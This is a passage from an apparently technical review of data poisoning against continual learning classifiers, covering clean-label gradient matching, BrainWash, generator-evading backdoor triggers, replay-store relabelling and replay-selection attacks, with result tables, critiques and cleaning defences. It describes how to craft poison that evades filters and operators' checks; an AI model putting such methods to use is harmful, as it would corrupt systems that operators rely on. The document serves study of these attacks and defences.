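### What the attacker has to know

Li and Ditzler assume a white-box attacker, who computes both gradients on the operator's own model. Liu and Ditzler also test grey-box and black-box attackers, who have to compute them on a stand-in model. The grey-box stand-in differs from the operator's model only in its random initialisation, while the black-box stand-in also has a different architecture. In the tests on regularisation-based methods, for example, it has 100 units in each hidden layer, compared with 400 in the operator's model. All three attackers need examples of the target task, because without them there is no template to match.

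### Measured damage from a few altered samples

Liu and Ditzler tested their attack in the same setting as label flipping, with task 1 as the target and poison only in tasks 4 and 5. The table shows accuracy on task 1, in per cent, for the white-box attacker. The margins are 95% intervals over ten runs.

| Learner and data | No poison | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 71.9 ± 3.0 | 68.0 ± 3.1 | 65.7 ± 4.3 |
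| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.8 | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 83.4 ± 1.0 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 68.8 ± 3.4 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 59.8 ± 3.0 |
| Generative replay, split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 ± 0.6 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 76.3 ± 0.8 | 75.6 ± 1.0 |
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 63.2 ± 3.3 | 59.7 ± 2.2 | 58.2 ± 1.4 | 55.7 ± 1.9 |
| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 64.8 ± 3.1 | 62.0 ± 1.8 | 58.2 ± 1.6 | 52.3 ± 1.5 |
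| SI, rotated MNIST | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 52.8 ± 1.7 | 49.3 ± 1.6 | 42.4 ± 1.8 |

The best evidence that a few clean-label samples can do damage is the 15-point loss on split MNIST at a 1% poisoning rate, or about 240 altered images. Label flipping at the same rate caused a 64-point loss, so matching the gradient of label-flipped samples reproduces only part of their effect.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the losses for EWC, online EWC, SI and split SVHN are within the noise. The EWC learner lost 3.5 points, for instance, but its intervals with and without poison overlap. At 3% and above, the intervals don't overlap in any row of the table. On split CIFAR-10, the learner lost 1.4 points to the white-box attacker at 1% and 2.7 points at 5%. The effect at 5% is probably real, but too small to matter much to an operator.

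Liu and Ditzler's figures only partly support their conclusion that the white-box attack is the most damaging. Against EWC at 5%, task 1 accuracy was 55.7% for the white-box attacker, 57.5% for the grey-box attacker and 59.6% for the black-box attacker, and the last figure is within the noise of the clean result. With replay on split MNIST at 1%, the results for the three attackers were within about a point of one another. On split SVHN at the same rate, the black-box attacker did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 64.5%. Keeping parameters secret may therefore not protect a learner that uses generative replay.

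The accuracy on task 5 casts some doubt on the comparison with clean training. With replay on rotated MNIST, it rose from 94.5% to 97.0% when 1% of the task's samples were altered, and it stayed near 97% at every poison rate and for every type of attacker. With 1% label flipping it was 94.7%. The altered images may have added useful variety to the training data, but that benefit would probably depend on how many there were. The clean-label runs may also have differed from the others in some way the paper does not describe. In that case, part of the six-point loss on task 1 could be ordinary forgetting in a model that learned its newest task more thoroughly. A control with random pixel changes of the same size would help separate these explanations, but PACOL does not include one.

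Li and Ditzler's earlier experiments needed far more poison. They altered 5% to 20% of the samples in every task after the first and averaged the results over five runs. On rotated MNIST, EWC's accuracy on task 1 fell from 73.2 ± 1.9% to 69.1 ± 1.3% at a 5% rate, and to 67.1 ± 1.3% at 20%. If each task has 60,000 images, the 20% rate means altering about 48,000 images for a loss of six points. SI was more sensitive, with accuracy falling from 59.0% to 44.8% at the 20% rate.

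On MNIST Fellowship, a stream of digits, clothing and another script, EWC's accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7 ± 2.7% to 53.3 ± 1.4% at a 15% rate. The figures for 20% are less reliable because the paper prints the same accuracies and error margins for EWC and online EWC on all three tasks, which suggests a copying mistake.

### Damaging a chosen earlier task

Gradient matching imitates the samples of another attack, but an attacker can also measure the harm to the old task directly. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*. They trained a second network, the attack model, which takes a clean image from the new task and produces a noise pattern to add to it. They limited the noise to 0.2 per pixel, twice Li and Ditzler's limit, and altered every image in the new task.

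The attacker trains the attack model by alternating between two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a temporary copy of the operator's model on the altered images, using the penalty that EWC or SI would apply, and records the copy's parameters along the way. In the second, the attacker simulates an update on altered images from each set of recorded parameters, measures how much the update harms the target task, and adjusts the attack model so that its noise increases the harm.

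Without any further restriction, the noise would damage other tasks as well, and users might lose trust in the model. Han and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the model's answers on the other old tasks close to what they were. If $w_0$ is the model before the new task, $w'$ the model after the simulated update and $A$ the data of the target task, the attack model maximises

$$L(w';A)-\sum_{k}D_k(w',w_0).$$

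The sum covers every earlier task except the target, and $D_k$ measures how far the answers on task $k$ have changed. This is a form of knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. LwF protects all old tasks this way, but the attacker leaves out the target.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on five-task streams, poisoning task 5 to target either task 1 or task 2. They also trained models on images with random noise. The table gives final accuracy on the target task, in per cent.

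| Data and learner | Target | No poison | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, EWC | Task 1 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 60.1 |
| Permuted MNIST, EWC | Task 2 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 56.3 |
| Permuted MNIST, SI | Task 1 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 51.9 |
| Permuted MNIST, SI | Task 2 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Split MNIST, EWC | Task 1 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 38.3 |
| Split MNIST, EWC | Task 2 | 74.2 | 64.6 | 55.6 |
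| Split MNIST, SI | Task 1 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
| Split MNIST, SI | Task 2 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 77.7 |

On permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels differently, the attack lowered accuracy on the target task by 30 to 40 points. Random noise lowered it by at most four, so most of the harm comes from the pattern the attack model has learned. The attack had little effect on the newest task. When the attacker targeted task 1 under EWC, accuracy on task 5 was 96.2%, compared with 97.0% without poison.

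The term that protects the other tasks also worked as intended on permuted MNIST. Under EWC, the average loss on tasks 2, 3 and 4 was 7.2 points without the term and 2.0 points with it, close to the 1.3 points lost to ordinary forgetting.

The results on split MNIST are much weaker. The clean models had already forgotten much of the earlier tasks, and the attack wasn't selective. When the attacker targeted task 1 under SI, that task lost 8.5 points, while task 4, which the attack should have left unaffected, lost about 13. Han and colleagues attribute this to the similar shapes of digits such as 1 and 7, which make it hard to alter one task without affecting another. They report no error bars for any of these results, so the differences of a few points on split MNIST could be due to chance.

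The attacker in this scheme needs the model and the training data of every task so far. An operator who uses EWC to avoid storing old data would not have that data. The experiments show that harmful data of this kind exists, but an outsider could rarely produce it by this method.

### BrainWash: attacking without the old data

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters and all the data for its next task, but no data from earlier tasks. The attacker also doesn't know which continual learning method the operator uses. The attacker recovers a substitute for the old data from the model itself.

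The attack begins with model inversion, which reconstructs plausible training images from a trained network. The attacker picks a class from an old task and adjusts an image until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. Since many meaningless images would also pass this test, the attacker favours images that are smooth and whose internal activations match the averages and variances the network stored during training. The reconstructed images only approximate the old data, but the attack worked about as well with them. On CIFAR-100 under EWC, it caused 28.8 points of forgetting with reconstructed images and 28.2 with real old data. When the images came from inversion without the extra conditions, the attack still caused 23.6 points, compared with 5.2 points of forgetting without the attack.

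The attacker then looks for changes to the new task that maximise the loss on the reconstructed images. Let $\hat A_t$ be the reconstructed data of old task $t$, and let $(x_i,y_i)$ be the $N$ samples of the new task $T$. Each old task has its own output layer, with parameters $v_t$, on top of a network body $w$ that all tasks share. The attacker chooses a change $\delta_i$ for every new image so as to solve

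$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{t<T}L\big(w^*(\delta),v_t;\hat A_t\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \big(w^*(\delta),v_T^*(\delta)\big)\text{ minimises }\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(w,v_T;x_i+\delta_i,y_i\big),$$

and every pixel change stays below $\epsilon$. In the outer problem the attacker does as much harm as possible to the old tasks, and in the inner one a learner trains normally on the altered images. The old output layers stay fixed in this calculation. The attack therefore works by shifting the shared body, so that the old output layers receive features they can no longer classify correctly.

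An exact solution would require the attacker to trace the effect of every pixel through all of training. Abbasi and colleagues instead simulate a single training step from the model's current parameters. They also leave out any penalty on parameter changes, because the attacker doesn't know which penalty the operator uses.

They distinguish two attackers. The "reckless" attacker solves the problem as written and ignores how badly the model learns the new task. The "cautious" attacker expects the operator to test the model on clean data from the new task, and so subtracts a further term from the outer objective:

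$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(w^*(\delta),v_T^*(\delta);x_i,y_i\big).$$

The weight $\eta$ determines how much forgetting the attacker will give up to keep the new task's accuracy respectable.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, each with ten tasks, and on tinyImageNet with 20. All three contain colour photographs, and every task has ten classes. The five learners were EWC and four newer regularisation-based methods, AFEC, ANCL, MAS and RWALK. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the old tasks, on average, between learning them and the end of training. "Noise" means uniform random changes within the same limit.

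| Data and learner | No attack | Noise, 0.1 | Reckless, 0.1 | Noise, 0.3 | Reckless, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, EWC | 5.2 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-100, AFEC | 2.9 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ANCL | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, MAS | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, RWALK | 6.0 | 5.1 | 14.5 | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| miniImageNet, EWC | 3.9 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
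| miniImageNet, AFEC | 1.3 | 1.4 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 38.2 |
| miniImageNet, ANCL | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 14.1 |
| miniImageNet, MAS | 6.7 | 6.9 | 30.3 | 18.8 | 38.4 |
| miniImageNet, RWALK | 5.6 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| tinyImageNet, EWC | 0.4 | −0.7 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 25.9 |
| tinyImageNet, AFEC | 1.3 | 2.8 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| tinyImageNet, ANCL | 1.7 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| tinyImageNet, MAS | 1.1 | 1.8 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
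| tinyImageNet, RWALK | 14.1 | 14.6 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 33.3 |

The results at a limit of 0.1 are more convincing than those at 0.3. Random noise of size 0.1 caused little extra forgetting, while the attack caused more in all 15 cases. At 0.3, random noise did considerable damage, and for RWALK on CIFAR-100 it did more than the attack. A limit of 0.3 is also large, since it allows a pixel value to change by about 76 on a scale of 0 to 255.

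Abbasi and colleagues single out ANCL and RWALK as the most resistant methods, based on the miniImageNet results. The ranking doesn't hold on CIFAR-100, where ANCL lost 30.4 points at the higher limit, more than any other method. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of these differences would recur.

The cautious attacker only partly hid the damage. On CIFAR-100 under EWC, accuracy on the new task was 68.3% without an attack. At the 0.1 limit, it fell to 58.8% with the cautious attacker and 51.0% with the reckless one. At the 0.3 limit, it fell to 42.2% and 25.5% respectively. An operator with a clean test set and a rough idea of the expected accuracy would notice most of these drops. The damage was better hidden under MAS on CIFAR-100 at the 0.1 limit, where accuracy on the new task fell only from 62.6% to 61.4% while forgetting rose from 1.8 to 5.8 points.

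Raising $\lambda$, the weight of EWC's penalty on parameter changes, slightly reduced the forgetting caused by the attack, but it hurt the model's performance too much to be a useful defence. The researchers also split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and attacked at different points in the stream. The attack caused 17.5 points of forgetting when they poisoned task 10 and 14.0 when they poisoned task 20, compared with 1.4 and 2.2 in clean training.

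All five learners in these experiments use regularisation. In *BrainWash* (2025), an online summary of the research, Vanderbilt University also claims success against methods that use memory replay.

### Few samples or small changes to every sample

In these papers, "small" can refer to the number of samples the attacker alters or to the size of the change to each one. The following table lists the two separately.

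| Attack | Samples altered | Largest pixel change | Old data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ditzler | 5–20% of each later task | 0.10 | Target task |
| Liu and Ditzler | 1–5% of the last two tasks | 0.06 or 0.10 | Target task or a similar sample |
| Han and colleagues | All of the last task | 0.20 | Every earlier task |
| Abbasi and colleagues | All of the last task | 0.10 or 0.30 | None |

A contributor who supplies one image in a hundred could carry out the attack in PACOL, given enough knowledge of the target task. In the main experiments of BrainWash, the attacker must control the whole new task, which on CIFAR-100 means 5,000 images. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about how few samples an attacker needs.

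Abbasi and colleagues varied the number of altered images in one experiment, on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. Forgetting increased with the share of altered images, and they report that the attack remained effective at low rates. But they calculate the rate over the whole stream, so their rate of 2% is a poison rate of 10% in the last task, or 1,000 images.

An attacker who controls a whole task may not need to optimise the alterations. Pawlak and colleagues applied ordinary image corruptions to part of CIFAR-10 and compared joint with sequential training. The corrupted images did not reduce accuracy on the other classes in joint training, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell when the same images formed one task in a sequence. This supports the view that sequential training makes a learner more vulnerable, but only to heavy corruption of one task, not to a few carefully altered images.

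Newer work has not settled whether clean-label attacks become stronger against modern replay methods. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) tested four attacks that alter images but keep their labels on a stream of ten CIFAR-10 tasks with one class each. The attacks altered an average of 2,146 to 2,397 of the 5,000 images in a task and required access to the model or a good copy of it. One attack, which makes the new class resemble an old one to the model, increased forgetting in more than 60% of the tested cases for iCaRL and ER-ACE, two methods that replay stored images, but not for DER, which freezes the feature extractors it built for old tasks. After another attack, which pushes the altered class away from the next one, average forgetting was negative under all three methods, meaning that accuracy on old classes improved.

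These attacks were also easy to notice because, in the version that increased forgetting, accuracy on clean test images of the altered class fell to nearly zero. Kluss and Bunzel were mainly interested in whether the model could still learn new classes and did not test gradient matching, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of PACOL. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) leave images and labels unchanged and manipulate only which stored samples are chosen for replay.

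## Poison and replayed data

Replay can either counter poison or preserve it. If the memory is clean and the new batch contains mislabelled zeros, the replayed zeros have correct labels, which counteract the wrong ones. If the poison is in the memory, the learner trains on it again at every later task, even when all the new data is clean.

### How often a learner replays a stored sample

The one-parameter example from the discussion of label flipping can show both effects. In that example, correct samples of task A pull $u$ towards 1, mislabelled ones pull it towards −1, and the model answers A correctly as long as $u$ is positive. Suppose the replayed A samples have weight $c$, a share $s$ of them have wrong labels, and the new batch adds further mislabelled samples with weight $p$. The pulls balance at

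$$u=\frac{c(1-2s)-p}{c+p}.$$

With a clean memory, $s=0$ and the formula is the same as for a penalty, with $c$ in place of $\lambda$. If $c=0.25$ and $p=0.01$, $u$ settles at 0.92. With a poisoned memory and clean new data, $p=0$ and $u$ settles at $1-2s$, which is 0.98 when 1% of the labels in memory are wrong and −1 when all of them are. Longer training or a larger memory doesn't help, because only the share of wrong labels matters.

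Replay also repeats some samples far more often than others. Suppose the operator goes through the 12,000 images of each split MNIST task once, and pairs each new image with one drawn at random from a store of 300. Each stored image is replayed about 40 times per task. An image from task 1 that stays in the store to the end is replayed about 160 times during the four later tasks, while the learner sees an unstored image only once.

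Few images stay that long. Under reservoir sampling, a common way to fill the store, every image seen so far has the same chance of being in it, which is $300/n$ after $n$ images. The average task 1 image therefore comes up

$$\int_{12{,}000}^{60{,}000}\frac{1}{300}\cdot\frac{300}{n}\,dn=\ln 5\approx 1.6$$

times in the later tasks. An attacker who poisons 120 images of task 1 can expect about three of them to be in the store when the task ends, among 297 clean ones. Replay gives this attacker little extra help. It gives much more to someone who can choose what goes into the store or change it afterwards.

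In experiments on single-task poisoning, a store of clean samples weakened the attack. Generated samples are a less reliable defense, as the label-flipping results in PACOL showed, and an attacker can also poison the generator.

### A pattern that the generator fails to copy

To poison a generator, an attacker has to get wrong labels into its training data without spoiling the classifier that learns from the same data. If the classifier did poorly on the current task, the operator would notice and could discard the batch. Kang, Shi and Zhang solved this problem with a backdoor whose trigger the generator can't reproduce (*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, 2023).

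The attacker trains a small network to generate a separate trigger for each image, which changes up to 5% of the image's pixels. In the main experiments, 60% of each task's images are clean, and 25% have their own trigger and a wrong label. The other 15% have a trigger generated for a different image and keep their correct label, which trains the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

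The classifier learns to give the wrong answer when an image contains a matching trigger and the right answer otherwise. Test images have no trigger, so accuracy on the current task stays high. The generator then learns from the same data, but it can't reproduce the trigger, which depends on each image in a complicated way, so it produces images with wrong labels and no trigger. When the next task begins, the classifier trains on these images as examples of the old task and starts to misclassify ordinary images. By then the operator no longer has the old data.

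Kang and colleagues checked that the generator drops the image-dependent trigger. When 90% of the training images had this trigger, only 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square, by contrast, appeared on about the same share of generated images as training images. Varying the trigger was not enough to make the generator drop it, since the generator easily reproduced shapes with random colours and positions.

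The attacker can alter only the current task's data and has no access to the operator's classifier, generator or replayed images, so the attack relies on stand-in models. The table shows approximate accuracy on past tasks after the attack, in which the attacker poisons each task in turn.

| Data | Wrong label and trigger | Correct label and trigger | Accuracy on past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 25% | 15% | 25% |
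| Split MNIST | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Split MNIST | 5% | 5% | above 70% |
| Split MNIST, stand-in classifier of another design | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Clothing, then digits | 25% | 15% | 17% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |

On the stream of clothing and digits, accuracy on the clothing stayed at 66% with clean replay but fell to 14% without replay. The attack removed nearly all the benefit of replay on this stream and all of it on split CIFAR-10.

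These attacks need a lot of poison. The attacker alters about 4,800 of the 12,000 images in each split MNIST task at the main setting, and about 1,200 at the lowest. The two results at the lowest setting are hard to reconcile, because the attacker with the less accurate stand-in did far more damage. The paper gives no error margins, so the difference could be chance, and the experiment behind the 35% figure needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

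The wrong labels may not explain all of the forgetting. Kang and colleagues used a classifier trained on clean digits to check the generated images after task 5, and its predictions differed from 24% of the labels. In the one-parameter example, a memory with 24% wrong labels leaves $u$ at 0.52, and the model still answers correctly. Only about 5 of the 24 percentage points come from confusing the two digits of one task. In the rest, the label and the prediction belong to different tasks, so either the wrong labels crossed between tasks or the classifier misclassified malformed images. Poor image quality could also have contributed, since the poisoned generator tends to turn triggers into random noise.

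The attack also depends on the kind of generator. All the generators in these experiments take a label as input and produce a matching image, so the generator stores the wrong association. In the scheme of Shin and colleagues, the previous classifier labels the generated images instead. The poisoned classifier still labels images without a trigger correctly, so that scheme might repair many of the labels, which would be simple to test.

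For comparison, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels without adding triggers. Accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task on, which any operator would notice. The drop is surprisingly large given that three quarters of the labels were correct, and the paper doesn't explain it.

As a defence, they applied an outlier filter, a ν-SVM, to the generated images before the classifier trained on them. With removal budgets of 15%, 25% and 35%, accuracy on past split MNIST tasks still fell below 50%, and on split CIFAR-10 it fell almost to zero. The same filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels. The researchers did not try filtering the incoming data before the generator learned from it, when the mislabelled images still look like ordinary digits.

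They also considered neural cleansing, which searches a trained model for one pattern that makes it assign every image to the same class. They argue, citing earlier research on this kind of backdoor, that it would fail because each trigger works on only one image, but they did not test it against their own attack.

### Flipping every label in the store

An attacker who can write to stored samples does not need a subtle trigger. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested such an attacker on a system that classifies network traffic. The system learns eight classes, one of normal traffic and seven of attacks, in four tasks of two classes each. After each task, it stores 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training records for replay.

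Ariffin and colleagues call these percentages the "poison rate", but they measure the size of the store. At all three sizes, the attacker changes the label of every stored record, and does so again each time the system rebuilds the store. By the last task, even the smallest store has about 6,800 mislabelled records.

Final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% with the 1% store and to 0.52% with the larger ones. A model without replay also scored 0.52%. These results fit the one-parameter example, in which the size of the memory makes no difference when every label in it is wrong. The experiment doesn't show how few poisoned records an attacker would need, because it never mixes correct and wrong labels in the store.

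The poisoned model probably learned the last task well and confused the old classes with one another, although the researchers conclude that it could not even learn the current task and put almost everything in a single class. The two classes of the last task make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%, so a model that learned them perfectly and got everything else wrong would have almost exactly the reported accuracy. The poisoned model also had a macro-F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, of 0.207, while a model that used only one of the eight classes could score at most 0.125.

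An operator who tested only the newest classes might miss the failure. In this case it would soon show up anyway, because normal traffic belongs to the first task and makes up about three quarters of the records.

In a second experiment, the attacker added a trigger to the timing values of some stored records and labelled them as normal traffic, so that attacks with the same timing would pass as normal. Overall accuracy stayed at 99.92% with the 1% store and 97.76% with the 10% store. The researchers report that 95% to 100% of attacks with the trigger got through, but they did not count these directly. They divided the number of extra errors, compared with a clean model, by the number of triggers added in that round. Three of the nine results were above 100%, including one at 220%, so the other six should also be treated with caution.

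Both experiments used one dataset and one random seed, with no defence. The attacker corrupted the store after every task, so the results do not support the researchers' claim that a single corruption would disable the system.

### Changing which samples the learner replays

In Amnesia, an attack by Sharshar and colleagues, the attacker controls only which stored samples are picked for replay and can't change those samples, the new data or the model. The attacker is either an insider or someone who has compromised the software that picks the samples. They can read the stored labels and a log of recent losses.

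The number of replayed samples is fixed, so extra practice on one class means less practice on another. The attacker gives each class $k$ a harm score $h_k$, normally its average recent loss, and chooses the class proportions $r_k$ so as to solve

$$\max_r \sum_k h_k r_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(r,r^0)\le\delta.$$

Here $r^0$ is the normal class mix and $D$ measures the distance from it. The limit $\delta$ is meant to keep the class mix close enough to normal to pass an audit. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the solution is $r_k\propto r^0_k e^{\alpha h_k}$, with $\alpha$ as large as the limit allows. If $D$ is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, the attacker moves replay from the classes with the lowest scores to those with the highest until the distance reaches $\delta$. Within each class, the attacker favours the samples with the highest loss.

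The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs with a store of 500 images. ER is ordinary stored replay, and ER-ACE is a variant that limits how much learning new classes disrupts what the model has learned about old ones.

| Data | ER, no attack | ER, KL | ER, total variation | ER-ACE, no attack | ER-ACE, KL | ER-ACE, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4 | 29.3 | 25.1 | 65.2 | 34.2 | 32.3 |
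| CORe50 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 68.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 44.2 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 23.5 | 13.1 | 10.5 |

These are large losses for an attacker who changes no data, but their cause is unclear. The method should use most of its allowed divergence of 0.1, but the paper reports that for ER-ACE on CIFAR-10 under the KL limit, 95% of batches had a divergence of at most 0.001, or 1% of the allowance. Each batch contained 50 replayed images. With ten equally common classes, replacing one image with one from another class produces a divergence of 0.004. By this measure the class mix hardly changed, though accuracy nearly halved.

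The paper's ablation also doesn't support the idea that the choice of samples within each class caused the damage. Favouring high-loss samples without the constraint raised ER-ACE's accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. Applying the constraint without the harm scores lowered accuracy to 45.1%, although in theory this should have left the normal mix unchanged. Someone needs to replicate the attack and record which images the learner replayed.

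Sharshar and colleagues note that the attack needs a labelled store and a known normal mix of classes. The attack is harder to hide when each batch contains only one or two images per class, because moving one image changes the mix noticeably. They suggest cryptographic logs of the draw and an outside source of randomness as defences, but did not test them.

### Cleaning the store

Removing bad samples before they enter the store could help against poison that arrives with the new data, but it can't stop an attacker who later relabels stored samples or controls which ones are replayed. Most of the relevant methods come from research on accidental label errors, starting with *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021). They found that wrong labels in the store speed up forgetting, and built a filter to keep them out.

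New samples first enter a temporary buffer that holds a few hundred. A network learns to recognise similar images without using their labels. The filter then compares all the images that share a label and treats the largest cluster as correctly labelled. Images close to many others in that cluster are most likely to enter the permanent store, and the final classifier trains only on that store.

Kim and colleagues tested this method with random wrong labels. The table shows, in per cent, its final accuracy, the final accuracy of ordinary stored replay, and the share of wrong labels that the filter removed.

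| Wrong labels | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, purified | Removed | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, purified | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.6 | 85.4 | 96.0 | 19.6 | 43.9 | 75.5 |
| 40 | 41.8 | 86.7 | 96.5 | 18.5 | 43.0 | 70.5 |
| 60 | 27.2 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 16.8 | 40.0 | 54.3 |

The filter is much weaker on photographs than on digits. On WebVision, a set of web images with real labelling errors, it made results worse. The full method scored 40.0%, while learning without labels and then using an unfiltered store scored 48.0%. The researchers suggest that abstract classes such as "Spiral" don't form clear clusters.

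An attacker could exploit the assumption about clusters. A few mislabelled zeros among many eights would stand out, so the filter would probably catch simple label flipping. It might also catch the mislabelled images of Kang and colleagues before the generator learned from them. But the filter checks only one buffer of images at a time. If the buffer holds 150 images labelled "eight" and 80 of them are similar-looking zeros that arrived together, the zeros form the largest cluster. Altered images with correct labels would also be hard to catch, because most of them still resemble their own class.

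Several newer methods deal with unreliable samples. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) describes a filter that checks each sample twice, at different times, and discards it if the two results disagree. *ErrorEraser* (2025) tries to remove the effect of wrong labels from the trained model. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed, pretrained network to choose samples that cover each class well, so the learner's poisoned parameters don't affect the choice.

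In malware detection, labels often become more accurate over time as antivirus engines revise their verdicts. *SEED* (2026) therefore proposes waiting one, three or eleven months before storing a new sample. The delay could defeat an attacker whose file fools the engines only at first, but it wouldn't help with labels that nobody revises.

*Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps doubtful samples but replays them less. Some replay methods prioritise stored samples whose loss is about to rise, because the rise suggests that the model is forgetting them. But a mislabelled sample's loss can also rise when the model is learning the right answer. The method therefore averages each sample's rise with those of similar samples nearby. If a sample's loss rises by 1, its neighbours' losses don't change,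 and the neighbours together have four times its weight, the averaged rise is 0.2.

The averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel out, but an attacker can make errors that agree. If the neighbours are also poisoned and their losses rise by 1 as well, the average increase stays at 1 and all of them get extra replay. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that systematic corruption can remain.

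No one appears to have tested any of these cleaning methods against a deliberate attacker. Kim and colleagues used random label changes, swaps between similar classes and real errors from the web, and the later methods also target unreliable labels or feedback. A method that stays accurate with 60% random errors may still fail against a much smaller number of samples chosen to get past its filter.

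## Which effects survive later clean training

An operator who discovers a poisoned source can cut it off, so that every later task is clean. The model may or may not then recover, however severe the initial damage. Training on each new task changes the parameters and could gradually erase the damage, but methods such as EWC are designed to keep new training from erasing the effects of earlier training.

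### Four meanings of persistence

Papers on poisoning call an effect persistent in at least four different situations.

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, the attacker adds poisoned images to every task after the first, including the last. Because the attacker still has access at the end of training, heavy damage at that point doesn't show that the damage would survive later clean training.

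Poison can also re-enter training through replay, either from stored samples or from a generator. Even when no poisoned sample remains anywhere in training, the model's weights can keep a false association, such as a link between a trigger and a label.

An attack may also erase something the model had learned correctly. If the model can no longer tell zeros from ones, and the operator has no zeros or ones left to train on, training on other digits is unlikely to restore that ability, even if the weights no longer contain any trace of the false labels.

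| Situation | What keeps the effect going | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated injection | New poison in each task | Cutting off the attacker's access |
| Stored poison | Replay of bad samples | Replacing the store or generator |
| False association | The model's weights | Training that changes those weights |
| Lost knowledge | Missing data from the old task | Correct samples of the old task |

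If a model forgets a trigger during further training, it goes back to judging the image by its content. Forgetting therefore undoes a false association, but it can't restore knowledge the model has lost.

### A clean third task in the worked example

In the one-parameter example used for label flipping, task A requires $u$ to be positive, and mislabelled A samples in task B pull $u$ towards −1. A later task C has clean data that doesn't involve $u$.

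Clean training repairs only the parameters it changes. If the operator uses no penalty, training on task C does not change $u$. After 5,000 steps on the poisoned task B, $u$ was −0.99, and it stays there however long the operator trains on C.

Now suppose the operator uses a penalty with a single anchor, the value towards which it pulls, and moves the anchor to the latest parameters after each task. Umer and colleagues write EWC in this form. With $\lambda=0.05$, a poison rate of 1% left $u$ at 0.67 after task B, and a rate of 10% would leave it at −0.33. Task C then minimises

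$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u-u_B)^2,$$

where $u_B$ is the value at the end of task B. The minimum is at $u_B$ itself, so $u$ stays at 0.67 or −0.33. During task B the penalty defended the correct value against the poison, and during task C it defends the corrupted one.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) points out that updates strong enough to remove a backdoor can also disturb useful knowledge.

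The outcome is better if the operator keeps a separate anchor for each task. With strength $\lambda_A$ for the anchor at 1 and $\lambda_B$ for the anchor at $u_B$, $u$ settles during task C at

$$u_C=\frac{\lambda_A+\lambda_B\,u_B}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}.$$

If the two strengths are equal, $u$ moves halfway back to the anchor at 1, from 0.67 to 0.83 or from −0.33 to 0.33. In the second case the model answers task A correctly again without seeing any new A samples, because the anchor records the old knowledge.

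The recovery could be even larger, because EWC calculates the second strength, $\lambda_B$, from task B's data, and only the poisoned samples in that data depend on $u$. If $\lambda_B$ is a tenth of $\lambda_A$ at the 10% poison rate, $u$ returns to 0.88. In a real network, samples that the model still gets wrong can contribute disproportionately to $\lambda_B$, which would reduce the recovery.

After a few clean tasks, EWC with a separate penalty for each task should recover some accuracy on the target task. Online EWC, which keeps a single running penalty, should recover less. In *PACOL* (2023), Li and Ditzler attacked both learners but stopped after the poisoned tasks, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

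In practice, clean tasks do share parameters with old ones. Suppose task C pulls $u$ towards some value $v$ with strength $k$, against a single anchor. Then

$$u_C=\frac{\lambda u_B+k v}{\lambda+k}.$$

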